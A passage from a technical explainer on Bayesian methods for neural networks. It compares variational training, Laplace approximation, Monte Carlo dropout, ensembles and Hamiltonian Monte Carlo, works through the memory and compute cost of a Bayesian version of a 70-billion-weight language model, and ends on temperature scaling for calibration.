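This works because, close to the mean, the gradient is roughly a constant plus c(θ − μ), where c is the curvature. After multiplication by (θ − μ)/σ², the constant part averages to zero over many draws, and the other part averages to c. A single estimate is very noisy, so IVON keeps a slow running average h, and sets

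σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ))

where λ is normally the number of training examples and δ is the strength of the weight decay. In the ImageNet run described below, with about 1.28 million images and a starting h of 0.05, σ began at about 0.004. The means move by the averaged gradient, including weight decay, divided by h + δ. Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, also keeps two running averages for each weight, so IVON needs about the same storage.

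Shen and colleagues trained three language models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on about 49 billion tokens. The largest, with 773 million parameters, had a perplexity on held-out text of 12.6 with IVON and 13.0 with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Perplexity is e raised to the average log loss per token, so lower is better. They say the two methods need nearly identical computing resources, which is true for their small image classifier but somewhat understates the difference for the language models. The 355-million-parameter model took 44.7 hours to train with IVON and 37.5 with AdamW, or 19% longer with IVON, possibly because their code was not fully optimised.

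These perplexities show that variational training can work at that scale, but they don't measure calibration. The evidence on calibration comes from image classification. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with IVON had an accuracy of 77.5% and an ECE of 0.022, against 76.6% and 0.038 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual optimiser for such networks. But the IVON figures average 64 forward passes per image. With a single pass at the mean weights, the ECE was 0.035, hardly better than with SGD. On CIFAR-100, a smaller image dataset with 100 classes, a ResNet-18 trained with IVON had an ECE of 0.152 at the mean weights, worse than the 0.113 with SGD, but averaging reduced it to 0.021. So IVON can learn a spread of weights with little extra computation, but most of the gain in calibration still requires many passes per image.

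IVON can also fail with some settings. When the initial h was 0.001 for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network got 9.9% of the images right, about what guessing would achieve. Although it was no more accurate than guessing, the network had an ECE of 0.003, the lowest of the 12 settings in that test.

### Curvature around a finished network

The Laplace approximation, which MacKay applied to neural networks in 1992, starts from a network that somebody has already trained. It treats the trained weights w\* as a peak of the posterior and approximates the log posterior around them by a downward-curving parabola:

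ln p(w | D) ≈ constant − ½ (w − w\*)ᵀ H (w − w\*)

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the log posterior falls in every direction. Exponentiating the parabola gives a bell curve centred on w\* with covariance H⁻¹. With a single weight and H = 400, the standard deviation is 1/√400 = 0.05.

H is too large to use in full when a network has many weights. For ResNet-20 it would have 272,000² (about 74 billion) entries and take up about 300 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Practical versions keep only the diagonal of H, keep only the blocks for each layer, or treat only the last layer's weights as uncertain. The last-layer version takes particularly little computation. It needs one training run and a pass through the data to measure the curvature, and each prediction takes one forward pass plus some extra arithmetic in the final layer.

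The approximation covers only one peak. It can be inaccurate even there, because the curvature at the top may not match the shape further out. Variational inference is less prone to this error because it evaluates the loss at draws from the whole bell curve. The last-layer version of the approximation also leaves out uncertainty about the weights in earlier layers.

### Dropout at prediction time

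Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at every step, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. Users normally turn dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. The same input goes through the network perhaps 50 times, with different units switched off each time, and the prediction is the average of the outputs.

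In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) showed that training a network with dropout before every weight layer is mathematically equivalent to an approximation of a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that defines a probability distribution over functions. They argued that networks trained with dropout already contain information about uncertainty that users had been discarding.

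The method needs one training run and stores one set of weights. Its variations are all copies of that one network with parts removed, so they don't include solutions far from it.

### Ensembles and a comparison

A deep ensemble is a set of networks that differ only in their random starting weights and, usually, the order in which they see the training data. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed deep ensembles as a source of uncertainty estimates in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), and recommended training each member with a proper scoring rule. An ensemble of five needs five training runs, five times the storage of a single network and five forward passes per prediction.

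Different starting points usually lead to different solutions, so an ensemble can cover several peaks of the posterior. But it includes only one point from each peak and weights every member equally, even if some peaks hold more of the posterior probability than others.

Shen and colleagues compared most of these methods using a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Accuracy | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
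| Ordinary training (SGD) | 91.9% | 0.288 | 0.040 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.1% | 0.289 | 0.053 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 91.5% | 0.284 | 0.033 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.9% | 0.242 | 0.008 |
| IVON | 92.7% | 0.219 | 0.008 |
| Ensemble of five SGD networks | 93.6% | 0.198 | 0.014 |
| Ensemble of five IVON networks | 94.4% | 0.179 | 0.029 |

IVON's developers ran this comparison on one small network, so the order of close results may not hold for other tasks. Some of the gaps are large, though. Bayes by Backprop did worse than ordinary training on both accuracy and calibration, while dropout cut the calibration error by four-fifths without a second training run. The ensembles had the best accuracy and log loss.

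The ensemble in the last row has the best log loss, but its ECE is more than three times that of a single IVON network. This is probably because averaging raises accuracy but lowers confidence wherever members disagree. If each member's confidence already matches its accuracy, the average tends to be underconfident.

### What the posterior predicts when someone pays for it

Izmailov and colleagues tried to measure how close each method comes to the true Bayesian average, which none of these results show. They ran HMC on 512 TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning, a scale they did not recommend for practical use. For CIFAR-10, they ran three separate walks, called chains, with a ResNet-20. They discarded the first 50 samples of each chain and kept the next 240, or 720 in total. Each sample took about an hour. The whole run took as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training,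 while the ordinary network they compared it with was trained for 500.

Nobody can prove that such a walk has covered the whole posterior. The researchers checked whether the chains agreed, and for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, a single chain varied almost as much as all three chains combined. Some individual weights still differed a good deal between chains, so the samples are better evidence about the posterior's predictions than about the weights.

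The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images and on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the same images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. The last column measures how far each method's predicted probabilities on the ordinary images were from those of HMC. A value of 0.1 means that, on average, 10 percentage points of probability would have to move between classes to make the two sets of probabilities match.

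| Method | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | Distance from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 0.074 (between chains) |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 0.110 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 0.115 |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 0.136 |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 0.190 |

(The accuracies are lower than in the previous table partly because this experiment did without data augmentation, the practice of training on flipped and shifted copies of the images.)

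HMC had the best accuracy and log loss of these methods on ordinary images, and also on CIFAR-100 and IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative. But ensembles and variational inference had the best-calibrated predictions on CIFAR-10, where HMC's confidences tended to be too low. The single SGD network was overconfident and had the worst ECE, while the other methods had similar ECEs.

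This does not contradict Bayesian theory. Averaging over the exact posterior gives calibrated predictions, on average, for problems drawn from the prior. That guarantee does not cover real photographs, because they do not come from a bell-curve prior over the weights of a ResNet.

Averaging mattered a great deal for HMC. On some test images, some samples gave the correct class a probability near 1 and others near 0. Averaging their predictions removed the overconfidence of the individual samples.

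The most surprising result was that, on corrupted images, HMC did worse than every approximation in the table that used less compute, and no better than one SGD network. Researchers often recommend Bayesian methods for this kind of distribution shift, where the inputs in use differ from those in training. At high levels of corruption, the single network was more accurate than all 720 HMC samples combined.

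Izmailov and colleagues traced part of the problem in a small network that reads handwritten digits. With heavy noise in the images, the SGD network was right almost 60% of the time and an individual HMC sample about 20%. The samples fit the training data less tightly than the SGD solution does. Averaging makes up for this looser fit on clean images, but not on noisy ones. The researchers conclude that good performance on corrupted data may be a sign that an approximate Bayesian method approximates the posterior badly.

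HMC was better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers mixed CIFAR-10 images with photographs of house numbers, HMC gave a random house number less confidence than a random CIFAR-10 image 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the ensemble. The posterior helped with detecting unfamiliar images but not with classifying them correctly, which is a separate task.

### Cold posteriors

A year earlier, Wenzel and colleagues had reported something more damaging, namely that the Bayesian average made worse predictions than a single ordinary network. They could improve it by sharpening the posterior with a temperature T:

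p_T(w | D) ∝ (p(D | w) p(w))^(1/T)

T = 1 gives the true posterior. A "cold" posterior has T below 1, which is equivalent to counting every training example 1/T times and raising the prior to the power 1/T. In the earlier example of a tumour scan, three sets of weights had posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the average prediction was 0.67. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and the average rises to 0.76. At T = 0.1 the first set has a probability of 0.99, and the average is 0.90, the same as the first set's own prediction.

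With a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the best temperatures were below 0.1, and even T = 0.0001 gave better predictions than T = 1. On the IMDB reviews, the best range was roughly 0.01 to 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues found that many successful Bayesian networks in earlier papers had also used cold posteriors, in at least one case because of a programming mistake. Researchers using variational inference had done much the same by multiplying the KL penalty by a factor below one.

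If the true posterior predicts badly, better approximations of it are of little use. So the team looked for a fault in their own sampling. They found none with their diagnostics, changing the batch size did not remove the effect, and their sampler agreed with HMC on small synthetic problems. They then suspected the prior. Networks with weights drawn from it put nearly all images into the same few classes, which is an unrealistic assumption about photographs. But making the prior wider or narrower did not help either.

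Izmailov and colleagues found a different cause, at least for the images: data augmentation. They reran the earlier team's code with and without it. With augmentation, cooling from T = 1 to T = 0.1 raised accuracy from 87.5% to 91.1%. Without it, the same cooling lowered accuracy from 86.9% to 85.2%. One explanation is that flipped and shifted copies give the network more information than the original images alone, but the formula for the posterior still counts each image once, and lowering the temperature compensates for the undercount.

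Wenzel and colleagues had considered this possibility and reported that cold posteriors remained when they removed such complications, though they called the experiment slightly inconclusive. Izmailov and colleagues concluded from the same appendix that T = 1 was nearly optimal. The rerun is the stronger evidence because it changes one ingredient at a time. Augmentation cannot explain the effect reported for the film reviews, which were not augmented. The dispute there is over whether the effect exists, since HMC did best at T = 1 and the original code with its default settings also did well at that temperature.

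Another explanation concerns the likelihood, the part of the model that describes how labels arise. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that the usual priors imply far too much noise in the labels. People carefully chose and checked the images in benchmarks such as CIFAR, so labelling one of them again would tell us little. A standard Bayesian classifier doesn't account for this and treats each label as weaker evidence than it is. Lowering the temperature gives each label more weight.

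*The Time for Sampling Is Now!* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026), a position paper, attributes much of the cold posterior effect to the combination of data augmentation and the choice of likelihood, and no longer treats the effect as a reason to distrust the posterior. It also argues that newer samplers need about as much computation as ordinary training. The explanation of the effect seems right as a defence of the theory, but it is less help to someone training an image classifier. They will almost certainly want augmentation, and must then either write a likelihood that accounts for it or tune the temperature on held-out data.

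### Whether ensembles and dropout count as Bayesian

The paper that introduced the ensemble method presented it as a non-Bayesian alternative, and the procedure doesn't explicitly involve a posterior. Izmailov and colleagues object to the label because, in their experiment, the ensemble's predictions were closer to HMC's than those of variational inference, which is Bayesian by construction. They conclude that ensembles do well because they approximate the Bayesian average better than many explicitly Bayesian methods.

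This argument does not hold for a straight line fitted to five scattered points by least squares. Every member of the ensemble, wherever it starts, ends at the same best line, so the ensemble shows no knowledge uncertainty, even though the posterior would still allow a wide range of slopes. Members of a neural network ensemble disagree because training can end at many different sets of weights, and nothing in the procedure makes their disagreement match the amount of missing evidence. Sommer and Rügamer call ensembles a strong baseline that is a valid approximation of the posterior only in special cases.

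The opposite is true of dropout, whose proponents claim a formal derivation but whose behaviour is in doubt. Suppose 100 identical hidden units each output 1, and the network has to learn weights that make their weighted sum equal 1. Dropout removes each unit half the time and doubles the output of those that remain. The weights with the lowest average squared error are 1/101 each, which gives an average output of 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.10. This spread is the same after ten training examples or ten million, whereas a posterior would narrow with more evidence. The user can adjust the dropout rate to get a more sensible spread, but the spread would then be right because of the adjustment, not because of Bayes' theorem.

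Shen and colleagues judge how Bayesian a method is by what its training optimises. They note that dropout and Laplace have variational interpretations, but that neither optimises the variational objective directly. Bayes by Backprop is more Bayesian than dropout by that standard, but it was much worse calibrated in their comparison, so how Bayesian a method is makes a poor guide to choosing one. It matters more when the spread itself is used, for example to decide whether collecting more data would help, because the uncertainty then has to shrink at the right rate as the data grow.

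The table below lists what each method requires and what it leaves out.

| Method | What to store | Training | Forward passes per prediction | Part of the posterior it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Every sampled set of weights (720 for Izmailov and colleagues) | One extremely long run per chain | One per sample | In theory none; in practice, regions the chains never reach |
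| Stochastic-gradient sampling | Every sampled set (27 for Wenzel and colleagues) | One long run per chain | One per sample | Distant peaks; batch noise and step size distort the spread |
| Bayes by Backprop | A mean and a spread per weight | One run | One per draw | Correlations between weights, and all peaks but one |
| IVON | A mean and a spread per weight | One run, about 20% longer for GPT-2 | One at the mean, or one per draw (64 for Shen and colleagues) | The same as Bayes by Backprop |
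| Laplace approximation | The trained weights and their curvature | One run, plus a pass through the data | One for the last-layer version, otherwise usually one per draw | Other peaks, and the shape of its own peak away from the top |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One set of weights | One run with dropout | One per random selection of units | Distant peaks; the dropout rate largely sets the spread |
| Deep ensemble | One set of weights per member | One run per member | One per member | The spread around each solution, and how probable each solution is |

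## What a Bayesian treatment of a large language model costs

The largest model used to test IVON was a language model with 773 million weights. Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, has about 90 times as many. Larger language models exist, but Meta published this one's dimensions, so anyone can calculate the resources a Bayesian version would need.

### Storing the posterior

At 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, the model takes up 140 GB, so it already needs two chips with 80 GB of memory each. The main ways of representing a posterior would have the following requirements.

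| What to store | How many numbers | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| One set of weights | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 140 GB |
| A mean and a variance for each weight | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 280 GB |
| Ten sets of weights | 7 × 10¹¹ | 1.4 TB |
| A full covariance matrix | 4.9 × 10²¹ | 9.8 billion TB |

Keeping a variance for every weight doubles the storage. A full covariance matrix would also describe the correlations between weights, but it has one entry for every pair, which is too many to store for a large language model even if the duplicates are left out. Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, note that drawing a sample from a full covariance matrix typically takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights. For 70 billion weights, that is about 3 × 10³² operations, which would take millions of years on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second.

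An ensemble of ten needs 1.4 TB, or 18 of those chips, and ten training runs. The runs can take place in parallel, which supporters of ensembles often count as an advantage, but even leading companies struggle to get enough chips to train one large model, as Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*.

Rounding every weight to 4 bits would cut the memory for the weights to a quarter. However, Heidelberg University's *Building AI That Knows When Not to Trust Itself* (2026) warns that an uncertainty method that works well before such compression may be much less useful afterwards.

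### Producing an answer

Averaging over ten sets of weights takes ten forward passes for every token. Each pass takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, so a model with 70 billion weights goes from 140 billion operations per token to 1.4 trillion. The chips also have to read ten times as much from memory. When a model serves one user at a time, reading the weights usually takes longer than the arithmetic.

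Storing a mean and a variance for each weight does not avoid this, because every forward pass still needs a complete set of weights. The program can keep ten sets in memory, which takes 1.4 TB again, or keep only the random seeds and regenerate each set when needed. Regenerating a set saves memory but requires generating 70 billion random numbers each time.

The model also has to remember the text. When it reads a token, each layer computes lists of numbers called keys and values, which later tokens use to look back at that token. The program stores them in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for the whole text each time it adds a token. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, the 70B model has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads each. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) gives the size of a head as 128 numbers.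 The cache for one token is therefore

80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (a key and a value) × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes,

or about 0.33 MB. A text of 10,000 tokens needs 3.3 GB. Meta had already made this smaller by letting the model's 64 attention heads share 8 key-value heads. Without sharing, the same text would need 26 GB.

Keys and values depend on the weights as well as the text, so two sets of weights produce different caches for the same sentence. Ten sets need ten caches, which take up 33 GB for 10,000 tokens. At the 128,000 tokens that the later Llama 3.1 models accept, one set of weights needs 42 GB of cache and ten sets need 420 GB.

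Drawing ten answers from one set of weights requires much less memory and data transfer. All ten use the same 140 GB of weights, and the chips can read each weight once and apply it to every answer. The answers also share the cache for the prompt, because the same weights applied to the same text produce the same keys and values. Only the answers need separate caches. The table assumes a prompt of 9,000 tokens and answers of 1,000 tokens.

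| | Weights in memory | Cache | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer from one set of weights | 140 GB | 3.3 GB | 10,000 |
| Ten answers from one set of weights | 140 GB | 6.2 GB | 19,000 |
| One answer, averaging ten sets at every token | 1,400 GB | 33 GB | 100,000 |

The ten answers don't reflect uncertainty about the weights, though, because they all come from one set. If those weights give a wrong answer a high probability, all ten may be that same wrong answer.

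### Averaging tokens and averaging whole answers

With an image classifier, it is obvious what to average, because each set of weights gives one probability per class. A language model's answer is a sequence of tokens, and there are two ways to average it. For a two-token answer y₁y₂ and S sets of weights, averaging token by token gives

[(1/S) Σₛ p(y₁ | wₛ)] × [(1/S) Σₛ p(y₂ | y₁, wₛ)]

and averaging whole answers gives

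(1/S) Σₛ p(y₁ | wₛ) p(y₂ | y₁, wₛ).

(Every probability here also depends on the question.) The second formula is the Bayesian model average. As Malinin and Gales (2020) explain in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, it assumes that the same set of weights generates every token in an answer. The first formula in effect lets the weights change from one token to the next.

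Suppose someone asks which Californian city a company has its head office in, and two sets of weights, A and B, can each produce "San Diego", "San Jose" or "Sacramento". A starts with "San" 90% of the time and then usually continues with "Diego". B starts with "San" only 10% of the time, and when it does, it usually continues with "Jose".

| | A | B | Averaged by token | Averaged by answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
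| "San" as the first token | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Diego" after "San" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| "San Diego" | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| "San Jose" | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Averaging token by token makes San Diego and San Jose equally likely, but neither set of weights gives San Jose more than 9%. The mistake arises because B's prediction counts for half of the average at the second token, even though B gives "San" a low probability as the first token.

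To get the right result one token at a time, the program has to reweight the sets by how well each predicted the answer so far:

weight of set s = p(answer so far | wₛ) / Σⱼ p(answer so far | wⱼ)

After "San", A has a weight of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9 and B has 0.1. The probability of "Diego" is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and 0.5 × 0.82 gives the correct 0.41.

In long answers, these weights can become very uneven. If A gives each token a probability 5% higher than B does, then after 100 tokens A's weight is about 130 times B's. The average is then almost identical to A's prediction, but the program still has to run a forward pass through both models for each token.

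A program can sample from the average over whole answers with less computation by picking one set of weights at random and using it to generate the entire answer. Generating ten answers from ten different sets then takes ten forward passes per token position, one for each answer, with no reweighting. The program still has to store or load all ten sets and process the prompt separately with each. If the user wants to know an answer's probability, the program also has to evaluate that answer with all ten sets.

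Averaging by token, though wrong in theory, can work slightly better in practice. Malinin and Gales trained ten translation models and combined them in both ways. On English to German, a single model scored 28.8 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations. Averaging by token scored 30.1, and averaging whole sentences scored 29.9. With six speech recognition models, averaging by token got 4.2% of words wrong on clear recordings, compared with 4.5% for averaging whole sentences. Malinin and Gales suspect that their search method favours the token average because it builds each sentence one token at a time.

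The two methods can also disagree much more than this. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for completions that were likely after both by multiplying the probabilities instead of averaging them. Multiplying the probabilities of whole completions favoured "Carl Sagan". Multiplying token by token, and rescaling at each step, gave too much probability to "a great guy", because "a" is a plausible next word after either prompt. As a check, they scored 200 completions with a single prompt that asked for a physicist and author. The correlation with those scores was 0.96 for the whole-completion method and 0.09 for the token-level method.

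The proposed remedy, sequential Monte Carlo, develops many partial answers in parallel. It gives each one a weight that corrects for the token-level error, and occasionally drops those with low weights and copies those with high weights. The result approaches the true combination as the number of partial answers grows, but the amount of computation grows too. Ten partial answers under ten sets of model weights would take 100 forward passes for each token position.

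Chan and colleagues also found that, across their text-generation tasks, multiplying the models' probabilities consistently gave better results than averaging them. Multiplying favours answers that have a reasonable probability under every model, while averaging keeps any answer that has a high probability under one. Someone who has ten models and mainly wants correct answers may therefore do better to multiply their probabilities, even though the Bayesian method is to average them.

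### What else the compute could buy

Papamarkou and colleagues strongly support Bayesian deep learning, but they accept that estimating uncertainty should require no more resources than producing a point output. If it requires more, they say, it might be wiser to use those resources to make the model more accurate.

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens. The compute for ten training runs of the 70B model could therefore train one model ten times as large on the same text, or one about three times as large on three times as much text. Instead of querying all ten models, a user could let the original model reason for ten times as many tokens.

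The user could also switch to Llama 3 405B, which has 126 layers and the same number and size of key-value heads per layer. It needs less of every resource counted here than ten sets of weights for the smaller model do.

| | Ten sets of 70B weights | One set of 405B weights |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights | 1,400 GB | 810 GB |
| Cache for 10,000 tokens | 33 GB | 5.2 GB |
| Operations per token | 1.4 trillion | 0.81 trillion |

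A fair test of the argument has to give the Bayesian method and its rival the same compute budget. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) came close to doing this for translation in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*. Their program generates a pool of candidate translations and chooses the one that is most similar to the others on average. Differently worded translations can therefore raise each other's scores, and the pool can include candidates from several sets of weights.

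They trained networks from scratch with IVON and compared three sources of candidates: the mean weights of one network, four sets of weights drawn from that network's posterior, and four separately trained networks. These are the BLEU scores.

| Source of candidates | Comparisons | English to German, random sampling | English to German, beam search | German to English, random sampling | German to English, beam search |
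|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set of weights | 400 | 23.37 | 27.56 | 33.69 | 35.90 |
| One set of weights | 1,600 | 24.30 | 27.53 | 34.53 | 36.07 |
| Four draws from one posterior | 1,600 | 24.31 | 27.52 | 34.59 | 35.78 |
| Four separately trained networks | 1,600 | 24.70 | 28.99 | 36.03 | 38.30 |

(Random sampling picks each token according to its probability. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial translations at each step.)

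When both use random sampling, the four draws from the posterior beat a single set of weights that makes only 400 comparisons. Given the same 1,600 comparisons, the single set does just as well, so almost all of the gain came from having more candidates rather than from the posterior.

The separately trained networks did better even with equal decoding budgets, by more than two BLEU points on German-to-English translation with beam search. But they needed four training runs, and the comparison did not include a single larger network trained with four times the compute. So the results support the opportunity-cost argument against a posterior with one peak, but do not settle whether it also holds against ensembles.

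Fine-tuning gave a different result. Daheim and colleagues adapted Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, by training a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a pair of small matrices added to frozen weights. Four draws from one posterior raised the English-to-German score from 19.73 to 20.89, close to the 21.24 for four separately trained adapters. They suggest that an adapter's posterior is easier to learn because it has few weights. On news summaries, however, one ordinary adapter trained with AdamW had a higher word-overlap score than any of the Bayesian versions.

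Accuracy is also only part of what a Bayesian method should provide. When Malinin and Gales gave their English-to-German ensemble French sentences, it often copied the French into its output with high confidence. The entropy of its average prediction was higher for a random French sentence than for a random English one only 27% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. By the best measure of disagreement between the members, the French sentence was more uncertain 80% of the time. A larger translation model might copy less, but its probabilities would still not show how much other plausible models disagree with it. The opportunity-cost argument is therefore weaker when the goal is to detect unfamiliar inputs than when it is to get better answers.

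### Whether sampling now costs as much as optimisation

In 2024, Papamarkou and colleagues, including David Rügamer, described stochastic-gradient sampling as slower to converge than ordinary training and still too computationally demanding for many uses. By 2026, Rügamer and Emanuel Sommer were arguing that sampling takes about as much computation as ordinary training.

The claim applies only to one chain, after ordinary training has found a good starting point for it. From there, Sommer and Rügamer say, sampling takes about as long as the training did, so one chain would take about as much computation as two training runs. Ten chains with separate starting points would take about 20 training runs, against ten for an ordinary ensemble. That is far less than the 60 million epochs that Izmailov and colleagues used, but it would still be very expensive for a model with 70 billion weights.

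Their most direct comparison of running times uses a network with three hidden layers of 16 units each, or several hundred weights, to predict the noise made by aircraft wings. One chain of 1,000 samples matched an ensemble of 35 networks and took less time. Sampling looks like the better choice for a task of that size, but Llama 3 70B has roughly 100 million times as many weights.

Sommer and Rügamer also collect results from larger networks.

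| Network and task | Weights sampled | Measure | Optimisation | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 images | 11.2 million | Log loss | 0.30 (ensemble) | 0.26 |
| | | Accuracy | 0.90 (ensemble) | 0.91 |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette images | 22 million | Log loss | 0.99 (ensemble) | 0.77 |
| | | Accuracy | 0.77 (ensemble) | 0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 images | 73 million | Log loss | 0.56 (averaged weights) | 0.31 |
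| | | Calibration error | 0.014 (averaged weights) | 0.005 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 218 million of 8 billion | Detecting unfamiliar text | 0.80 (one SGD model) | 0.95 |
| | | Log loss on English | 4.20 (one SGD model) | 4.40 |

("Averaged weights" means one network whose weights are the average of several sets from late in training.)

These results suggest that sampling can improve the probabilities from networks with tens of millions of weights, even where accuracy hardly changes. The table reports no running times, so the results don't show that the methods need equal compute. The largest fully sampled network in the table has 73 million weights, about a thousandth as many as Llama 3 70B.

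The language-model row comes from Duffield and colleagues, who fine-tuned only the last of the model's 32 layers on science textbooks. They ran ten sampling chains in parallel, then removed the last word from 100 scientific statements and asked the model to complete them. They repeated this with the statements translated into Samoan. The 0.95 is the chance that a random Samoan statement produced more disagreement between the ten sets of weights than a random English one. The single SGD model has only one set of weights, so its 0.80 is the chance that the Samoan statement produced predictions with higher entropy.

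A fairer baseline would have been an ensemble of ten networks trained with SGD. Duffield and colleagues note that with large data sets, the noise that turns an ensemble into a set of sampling chains becomes very small. Some of the gain may therefore come from having ten networks rather than from sampling. Entropy alone reached 0.90 when they averaged the ten sets.

Duffield and colleagues also took all the samples from one chain, which is the version that the claim about equal computation covers. Disagreement between those samples detected Samoan with a score of 0.17, far below the 0.5 that guessing would achieve. They think the chain stayed around one peak, so its samples were nearly identical and agreed even on unfamiliar text. For this task, the relevant amount of computation was therefore that of ten chains.

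The averaged model was also worse at predicting the English words. Its log loss was 4.40 instead of 4.20, which means that it gave the correct word about 18% less probability, on a geometric average. The difference may partly be chance, since the SGD result varied by about 0.14 between training runs. Telling Samoan from English is also an easy test, which a simple language detector could pass with very little computation. The experiment did not measure whether the disagreement also reveals false statements in English, which would be more useful to know.

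Even if a sampled network took no more compute to train than an ordinary one, it would still take much more to make predictions. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that prediction can take up to 1,000 times as long, even with the work spread over ten processor cores. They call this the main practical bottleneck once sampling is efficient. They recommend saving all the samples on cheap disks, then looking for ways to compress them into a smaller set that gives similar predictions. For the 70B model, 1,000 samples would fill 140 TB of disk. A large company could afford that much storage, but the samples have to be in fast memory when the model answers questions.

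They give a similar answer to the objection that nobody could store several copies of a model as large as GPT-5, saying that any organisation able to train such a model could store the copies. This is probably right, but it leaves out the cost of running the copies for every user.

Sommer and Rügamer are more cautious about whether language models would benefit. Their experiments suggest that averaging can improve perplexity, but they say the benefits for open-ended text are still unclear. Many different continuations can be reasonable, so uncertainty about the next token does not necessarily mean that the model lacks knowledge. They see a stronger case when a language model chooses from fixed labels, for example when it sorts patients by urgency. If each label is a single token, averaging tokens is also the same as averaging answers.

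For large models, they recommend keeping most of the weights fixed and sampling only a small part, such as an adapter. If one sampled only the last layer of the 70B model, as Duffield and colleagues did with the smaller one, ten versions of its roughly 0.86 billion weights would raise the memory for weights from 140 GB to about 155 GB. When all ten process the same text, the first 79 layers have to run only once and can share their cache. For 10,000 tokens, the cache would then grow from 3.3 GB to 3.7 GB instead of to 33 GB. But this posterior would include no uncertainty about the weights in those 79 layers.

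## Correcting confidence after training

Most of the methods described so far change how a network trains or need several forward passes for each prediction. It takes much less computation to leave the trained network unchanged and correct its confidence scores using labelled examples from outside its training data.

Guo and colleagues made this approach popular in 2017. Researchers had found in 2005 that neural networks were usually well calibrated on yes-or-no questions, so the overconfidence of newer, larger classifiers surprised Guo's team. They removed most of the calibration error by dividing a network's raw scores by a single fitted number.

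| Network | Data | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (a small design from 1998) | CIFAR-100 images | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-100 images | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-10 images | 0.046 | 0.008 |
| DenseNet, 161 layers | ImageNet images | 0.063 | 0.020 |
| Deep averaging network | 20 News articles | 0.080 | 0.041 |
| Deep averaging network | Reuters articles | 0.009 | 0.009 |

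Calibration got worse as the researchers made networks deeper or wider, and as they reduced weight decay. They suggested a cause, without claiming to have proved it: once a large network classifies almost every training example correctly, it can still lower its training log loss by becoming more confident. In one stretch of training on CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on the same test images rose, which means the network's probabilities got worse even as it chose classes more accurately.

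### Temperature scaling

The raw scores behind a classifier's probabilities are its logits. Temperature scaling divides every logit z by the same positive number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

pₖ = e^(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

T = 1 gives the ordinary probabilities. A higher temperature makes them more even and a lower one makes them more extreme. (The temperature of a cold posterior changes the distribution over weights, whereas this one changes only the output.) The procedure has four steps:

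1. Set aside some labelled examples as a calibration set.
2. Run each one through the network once and save its logits.
3. Find the T that gives the lowest average log loss on these examples.
4. Divide the logits of every later input by that T.

The third step takes a fraction of a second. Temperature scaling then adds only one number to store and requires no extra forward pass, so it is a natural baseline for methods that need more computation and storage, such as ensembles.

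Here are the probabilities for one input with logits of 4, 2 and 1.

| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Dog | 2 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Fox | 1 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

Dividing the three logits by the same positive T keeps the classes in the same order, so the network's accuracy doesn't change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property.

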